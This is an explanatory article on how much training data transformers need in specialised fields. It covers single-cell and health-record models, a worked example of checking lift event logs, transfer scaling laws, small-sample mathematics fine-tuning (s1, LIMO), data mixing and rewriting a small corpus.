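In biomedicine, transformers trail simple methods even on some large datasets. A single-cell dataset records how active thousands of genes are in each cell, and models such as Geneformer and scGPT treat the genes as tokens. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two models, without further training, produce internal vectors that group cells by type. A basic method that keeps only the genes that vary most between cells did better than both.

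They also compared an untrained scGPT with versions trained on 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and 33 million cells from across the body. Training helped, but the version trained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than the one trained on 10.3 million, even on some tissues other than blood and bone marrow. DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues trained hundreds of models on subsets of 22.2 million cells and found that performance levelled off at a fraction of the full set.

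A lack of cells therefore does not explain why these models performed worse than the basic method. The training task may be a poor match for the test, since learning to predict hidden genes does not necessarily produce vectors that separate cell types. By contrast, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that larger and more diverse collections consistently improved Geneformer's predictions. Geneformer's developers have since expanded its training set to about 104 million cells. The variety of cells may matter more than their number, because cells from one donor share that donor's genes and the laboratory's methods.

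Models of health records scale more like language models. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) fitted scaling laws to transformers trained on patients' records. With ten times the computation, the best model was 2.2 times as large and trained on 4.9 times as many tokens, whereas under the 2022 scaling law for text, each would grow about threefold. If this holds, large models of health records need even more data per parameter than language models do. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) also found power laws for models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Neither paper establishes the minimum amount of data a small model needs.

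Evidence from body sensors is mixed. *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) describes a skin conductance model trained on 5%, 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a dataset. Its developers concluded that they needed the full dataset to beat existing methods, but they tested this on only one task, distinguishing mental effort from relaxation. For heart signals, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models with a few million parameters matched or outperformed much larger ones.

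### Checking a particular dataset

The answer varies so much between fields that it is worth checking a dataset before choosing a model. Most checks need only counting and a few small training runs. Suppose a maintenance company has event logs from 300 lifts, each in a different building. Each log contains 5,000 events of 40 kinds, so D is 1.5 million. The engineers suspect that when a door reopens, an emergency stop becomes more likely 20 events later, and they want to know whether a transformer could learn this.

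The engineers begin by counting independent examples. For predictions about new lifts, the sample size is the 300 lifts, not the 1.5 million events. The engineers hold out 60 whole lifts, 30 for tuning and 30 for the final test, which leaves 240 lifts and 1.2 million events for training.

Next they estimate how often the pattern occurs. Door reopenings make up 2% of training events and emergency stops 1%, so there are 24,000 reopenings and 12,000 stops. A stop comes exactly 20 events after a reopening 330 times. Small transformers have learned some artificial rules and invented facts from a few hundred occurrences, so the pattern is not obviously too rare to learn. Cable faults are much rarer, at one per 10,000 events, so by chance a fault would come 20 events after a reopening only two or three times in the whole training set.

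Third, the engineers check whether the correlation exceeds sampling noise. If stops and reopenings were independent, they would expect 1.2 million × 0.02 × 0.01 = 240 occurrences, with a random variation of about 15. The excess of 90 is nearly six times that. But events within a lift are not independent, and a few faulty lifts could produce most of the excess. The engineers therefore draw 240 lifts at random from the training set, allowing repeats, and recount. Over many draws, the count varies by about 25, so the excess is 3.6 times the noise.

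That is convincing for a pattern they chose in advance. If they had searched all 1,600 ordered pairs of events at 50 distances, they should expect about 13 links this strong by chance, so they would need to confirm any discovery on the held-out lifts.

They then fit simple baselines. Assigning equal probability to each of the 40 kinds of event gives a loss of 3.69 nats. Using overall event frequencies gives 2.85, using the previous event gives 2.10, and using the previous two gives 1.92. Counting works with two previous events because the 64,000 possible triples occur about 19 times each on average. With three previous events, the average count per possible sequence would fall below one.

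Finally, they plot a learning curve by training a small transformer and the best counting model on increasing numbers of lifts. They tune the weight decay and the number of epochs at each size.

| Training lifts | Training events | Counting model, loss in nats | Transformer, loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150,000 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| 60 | 300,000 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 120 | 600,000 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
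| 240 | 1.2 million | 1.92 | 1.79 |

A pilot study with 60 lifts would have supported the small-data argument, but by 120 lifts the transformer is ahead. The last three doublings of the data lowered its loss by 0.22, 0.17 and 0.12 nats, so data from another 240 lifts would probably help. The engineers should repeat each run with different random selections of lifts, because a lead of 0.05 nats could be due to chance.

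The curve does not show whether the transformer has learned the link between reopenings and stops. After a reopening, the chance of a stop 20 events later is about 1.4% instead of 1%. Learning this perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 0.00001 nats, far too little to see in the table. To test for it, the engineers have to compare the probability the transformer gives to a stop 20 events after a reopening with the probability it gives elsewhere. If both are about 1%, the transformer has missed the pattern, even though it beats every baseline on average. A logistic regression whose only input is whether a door reopened 20 events earlier could still estimate the effect from the same logs.

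## How pretraining on other data lowers the requirement

Most people with a small dataset start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a large general dataset, rather than from random parameters. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. This can reduce the amount of their own data they need by a factor of hundreds, depending on how closely that data is related to the pretraining data.

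### Selecting instead of learning

Suppose a hospital wants to sort its notes into urgent and routine. A model trained from scratch has to learn from the notes alone that "angina" and "chest pain" are related, and that "no chest pain" means the opposite. A model pretrained on general text already represents these relationships in its internal vectors, so fine-tuning mainly has to find the combination of existing features that separates urgent notes from routine ones.

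Learning theory can roughly estimate how much pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples needed. If the right rule is one of K candidates, a learner needs about ln(K)/ε labelled examples to find a rule with an error rate below ε. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 140 examples with a million candidates and about 210 with a billion. A network that starts from random parameters has to choose from a vastly larger set. Pretraining shrinks the set, or at least ranks the useful candidates higher, much as a teacher that could already do a related sum helped a small transformer to generalise below its usual critical dataset size. If the set doesn't contain the right rule, the model has to build new features, and most of the reduction in examples disappears.

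Pretraining data can be artificial. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described TabPFN, a transformer for tables that they pretrained on about 130 million artificial tables. For each table, a program created a random network of causes and effects, generated rows from it and picked one column as the target. TabPFN learned to predict the target in some rows from other, complete rows. To apply it to a real table, the user gives it all the labelled rows as input, and it predicts the missing values without changing its parameters.

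On real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN predicted more accurately than earlier methods. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN was pretrained only on artificial tables, so it could not have been recalling facts about the test data. It had learned how columns tend to depend on each other. This is strong evidence that a transformer can work well on a small specialised dataset. But the rows of a table have no order, so the result does not carry over directly to sequences such as event logs. Those would first require a program that generates realistic artificial sequences.

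### The 2021 transfer law

The first widely used formula for the saving comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. At OpenAI, they trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

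T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

where F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. T and F are in characters, not tokens. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives:

| Python for fine-tuning, F | Effective data transferred, T | Total effective data, as a multiple of F |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 476 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
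| 30 million | 326 million | 12 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 2.6 |

A thousand times more Python raises the transferred amount only 3.5 times, so the multiplier falls sharply. The last row is the least reliable because the formula describes only data-poor training. The fit is loose even in the first row, since the paper's example for this model and dataset size gives a ratio of roughly 1,000.

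Larger models gain more from pretraining. A model ten times larger transfers 2.4 times as much data, about the same increase as training on a hundred times more Python would give. Models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving.

The pretraining data matters too. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent of F fell from 0.18 to 0.096. In the first row of the table, these values would raise T from 142 million to about 550 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that stray Python in the English text accounted for only a minority of the transfer.

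Pretraining could hurt performance when Python data was plentiful. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The researchers called this ossification because pretraining seemed to leave the parameters less able to adapt to new data. They did not check whether better tuning would remove the effect.

The multipliers are probably too high by today's standards, because the models trained from scratch were a weak baseline. The strong weight decay and ensembles that Kim's team used would narrow the gap, but a severalfold gain is too small to offset a factor of 476.

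### Newer measurements of transfer

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, and its constants come from a single target, Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a different formula to five datasets:

L = (A / p^α + G) / f^β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the irreducible loss. G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that would remain after unlimited pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on at most 1,100 examples from each dataset. The last two columns of the table use the fitted constants and assume unlimited pretraining.

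| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap, G | Irreducible loss, E | Excess loss, 10 examples | Excess loss, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented universe | 2.57 | 0.54 | 1.94 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

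Although the invented biographies are in ordinary English, they have the largest gap, probably because no pretraining text contains their facts. At the last checkpoint, the term A / p^α was about 0.05, so unlimited further pretraining on the same mixture would remove only about 2% of the excess loss on the biographies. For the mathematics papers, it would remove about 20%.

A small transfer gap is a good sign only if the total loss is also low. The cat genome has a small gap but a high fitted irreducible loss, so the gap does not mean that English text is good preparation for DNA. Barnett takes the high irreducible loss to mean that the genome has little learnable structure. With so few examples, though, the fitted value may also include loss from structure that a model would learn from more DNA.

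Other fields show a similar pattern. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fine-tuning reduced the data requirement on all six heart-signal tasks, most on the one closest to the pretraining task. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) describes 300 training runs on simulated sprays of particles. Adding hypothetical particles outside established physics to the pretraining data lowered the loss at every model size, and larger models benefited more.

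Theory is beginning to explain these results. One older type of bound adds a pretraining term to a fine-tuning term, so under that bound extra pretraining never makes a fine-tuning example more useful. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) identifies properties of pretrained models that reduce the number of target examples needed as pretraining grows.

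### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two teams used very few examples to teach the same open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to solve competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 difficult and varied questions, selected from 59,000 for which a Google model had written out its reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 800 problems with long, self-checking solutions. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 problems, and on MATH500, an easier set of 500. The teams tested the base model differently, so scores are comparable only within a study.

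| Study | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 at random from the pool | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 | 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| s1 | All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| LIMO | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 800 selected | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| LIMO | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |

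The example counts understate how much data was used. A LIMO solution can run to 16,384 tokens, so 800 of them could hold up to 13 million tokens, and training went through them 15 times. The problems were selected from tens of millions, and strong reasoning models wrote the solutions. The s1 experiment also doesn't settle whether 59,000 examples are better than 1,000. The AIME scores differ by one problem, and the 95% interval for the larger set runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, so more data may well have helped.

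Both teams think that the examples mostly brought out abilities the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise calls reasoning "latent in pretrained weights". The best evidence comes from an earlier version of LIMO, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 817 examples. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5 on the same examples. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Qwen1.5's pretraining included less good mathematical text and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1%, a difference that must come from the earlier training.

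The s1 training set supports the same conclusion, because only 53.6% of its solutions were correct. A model could hardly learn new mathematics from answers that are wrong nearly half the time, but it could learn to write long solutions and check its steps. That habit is partly new, because the base model still did worse than s1 when Muennighoff and colleagues let it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a model a new way of using what it already knows, but this gives little indication of how many examples it takes to teach that knowledge.

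Gains are more gradual when a model has to learn the style and habits of a whole body of text. The Visible Thoughts Project, announced in late 2021, planned to collect about 30 million words of stories annotated with the thinking behind them. In discussing what to expect from that much data, a programmer who had fine-tuned GPT models on many datasets said that a model could begin learning a task from a little data, but that it could take several orders of magnitude more before further data stopped helping. The programmer's largest example was GPT-J, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 120 million words of posts from the blogging site Tumblr. Its held-out loss was still falling at the full dataset size. Models that had partly learned a task usually failed at random across all of it rather than mastering some parts completely, though arithmetic was among the exceptions.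 This is one person's experience with models that are now old, but it fits the smooth curves of the transfer laws.

### Mixing scarce text with general text

Developers who train their own model can mix a small corpus into general text from the start. Too small a share of scarce text gives the model too little of it to learn from, while too large a share repeats the text so often that the model overfits. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studies this balance in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. The scarce data included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and the models had between 101 million and 805 million parameters.

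Let U be the number of unique scarce tokens, D the total number of training tokens and h the share of training spent on the scarce text. Each scarce token then appears r = h × D / U times. The law first calculates an effective amount of data,

D′ = (1 − h) × D + τ × U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R*)))

and then the loss on the scarce kind of text,

L = E + C / N^β + B × N^δ / D′^α + γ × h

The part of D′ multiplied by τ is the formula for repeated data from the section on repetition, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one. Repeats of the scarce text gradually stop adding anything, but the general text is always new, so D′ keeps growing. The factor N^δ accounts for larger models overfitting sooner, and γ × h is a penalty on the scarce text's share.

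In these mixtures, the best number of repeats reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual advice of about four for a dataset used alone. With 50 million German tokens available, the 101-million-parameter model did best when German made up 9.5% of its roughly 10.1 billion training tokens, which is about 19 repeats. The 539-million-parameter model trained for longer and did best with 1.9% German, or about 20 repeats. When German text was unlimited, adding English gave no benefit.

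Accepting a wider range of data can work better than repeating a narrow set more times. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and compared the top 1% (26 million tokens) with the larger but slightly lower-quality next 9%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the next 9%. When the sets were equal in size, the higher-quality text worked better. Someone with a few thousand cardiology notes might therefore gain more from adding notes from other departments than from repeating the cardiology notes ten more times.

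The law is useful but not exact. In the median case, the mixture it recommended wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture. When the law was fitted to smaller models and applied to a larger one, the waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. Mixing can also dilute rare facts too much for a model to learn them, as in Gu's experiments.

### Rewriting a small corpus

A single book usually gives each fact once or twice, while a model may need hundreds of varied statements to learn it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write those statements for another. Their corpus was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each document, GPT-4 first listed the important people, places and concepts. It then wrote a new text about how the items in each pair or group of three were related in that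 document. A document with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even one document can yield many different texts. This process produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original.

The team continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on this text, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the documents. Guessing would score 25%.

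| Model | Documents available during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the rewritten text | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Relevant passages retrieved | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the rewritten text | Relevant passages retrieved | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | No | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | Full relevant document | 86.1% |

Llama performed worse after training on the original 1.3 million tokens than with no extra training. Simple paraphrases helped much less than the texts about relationships, and the team stopped making them at 38 million tokens. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points.

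Rewriting a source adds no new observations. In Yang and colleagues' mathematical model, the source links A with B and B with C, and the synthetic text includes the link between A and C. Accuracy levels off once the text includes everything that follows from the source. GPT-4 may have added some knowledge, but the trained Llama scored higher than GPT-4 did without access to the documents, so much of the gain must have come from the corpus.

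Rewriting requires a model that can already explain the material. It suits company manuals or medical guidelines but not sperm whale codas, because no existing model can explain how two codas are related. Retrieval, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, is simpler and scored higher on its own. Rewriting is most useful when a model must draw on a whole corpus at once, or when the documents aren't available when the model is used.

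### Where transfer stops helping

Pretraining helps little with structure that the general data lack. Text and Python look very different, but Python files contain English comments and names, and both have long-range structure. Data from a vibration sensor may share much less with either. Pretraining is therefore not guaranteed to help, but the engineers can test whether it does with the learning-curve check from the lift example. They can fine-tune a pretrained model and train another from scratch on 30, 60, 120 and 240 lifts. If the two curves soon meet, pretraining has added little beyond what a model can learn from the logs.

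Facts transfer less well than skills. GPT-4 scored 35 points higher with the documents than without them, although it could read and reason equally well in both cases. General pretraining cannot supply last month's repair records or a patient's test results. The owner of such data has to provide it, through retrieval or enough varied training text.

Fine-tuning can also damage what the model knew before. Yang and colleagues suspect this is partly why training on the raw books lowered accuracy, since heavy training on a narrow corpus may harm a model's general command of English. They mixed general web text into their training to limit the damage. Béthune and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning data prevented forgetting in their experiments, even when it made up just 1% of the mix. Mixing from the start has a similar effect on what the model knows outside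 the target data. As the German corpus of Sedova and colleagues grew from 50 million to a billion tokens, the best share of German in the mix grew too, and the smallest model's average score on English tests fell from 43.7% to 39.7%.

Finally, pretraining makes small-data results harder to trust, because the test questions may have been in the pretraining text. Both mathematics teams removed fine-tuning problems that overlapped with their tests, but the test problems may still have been in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. A test written after the model's release is more convincing. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, the 817-example model scored 44.6%, compared with 57.1% on the 2024 problems, according to the project's code page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025). The drop is about four problems out of 30 and could be due to contamination, chance or harder questions. The later score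 is still far above the base model's 16.5% on the 2024 problems, so most of the improvement was probably real. People with private records can run a cleaner test by holding out data that has never been published.
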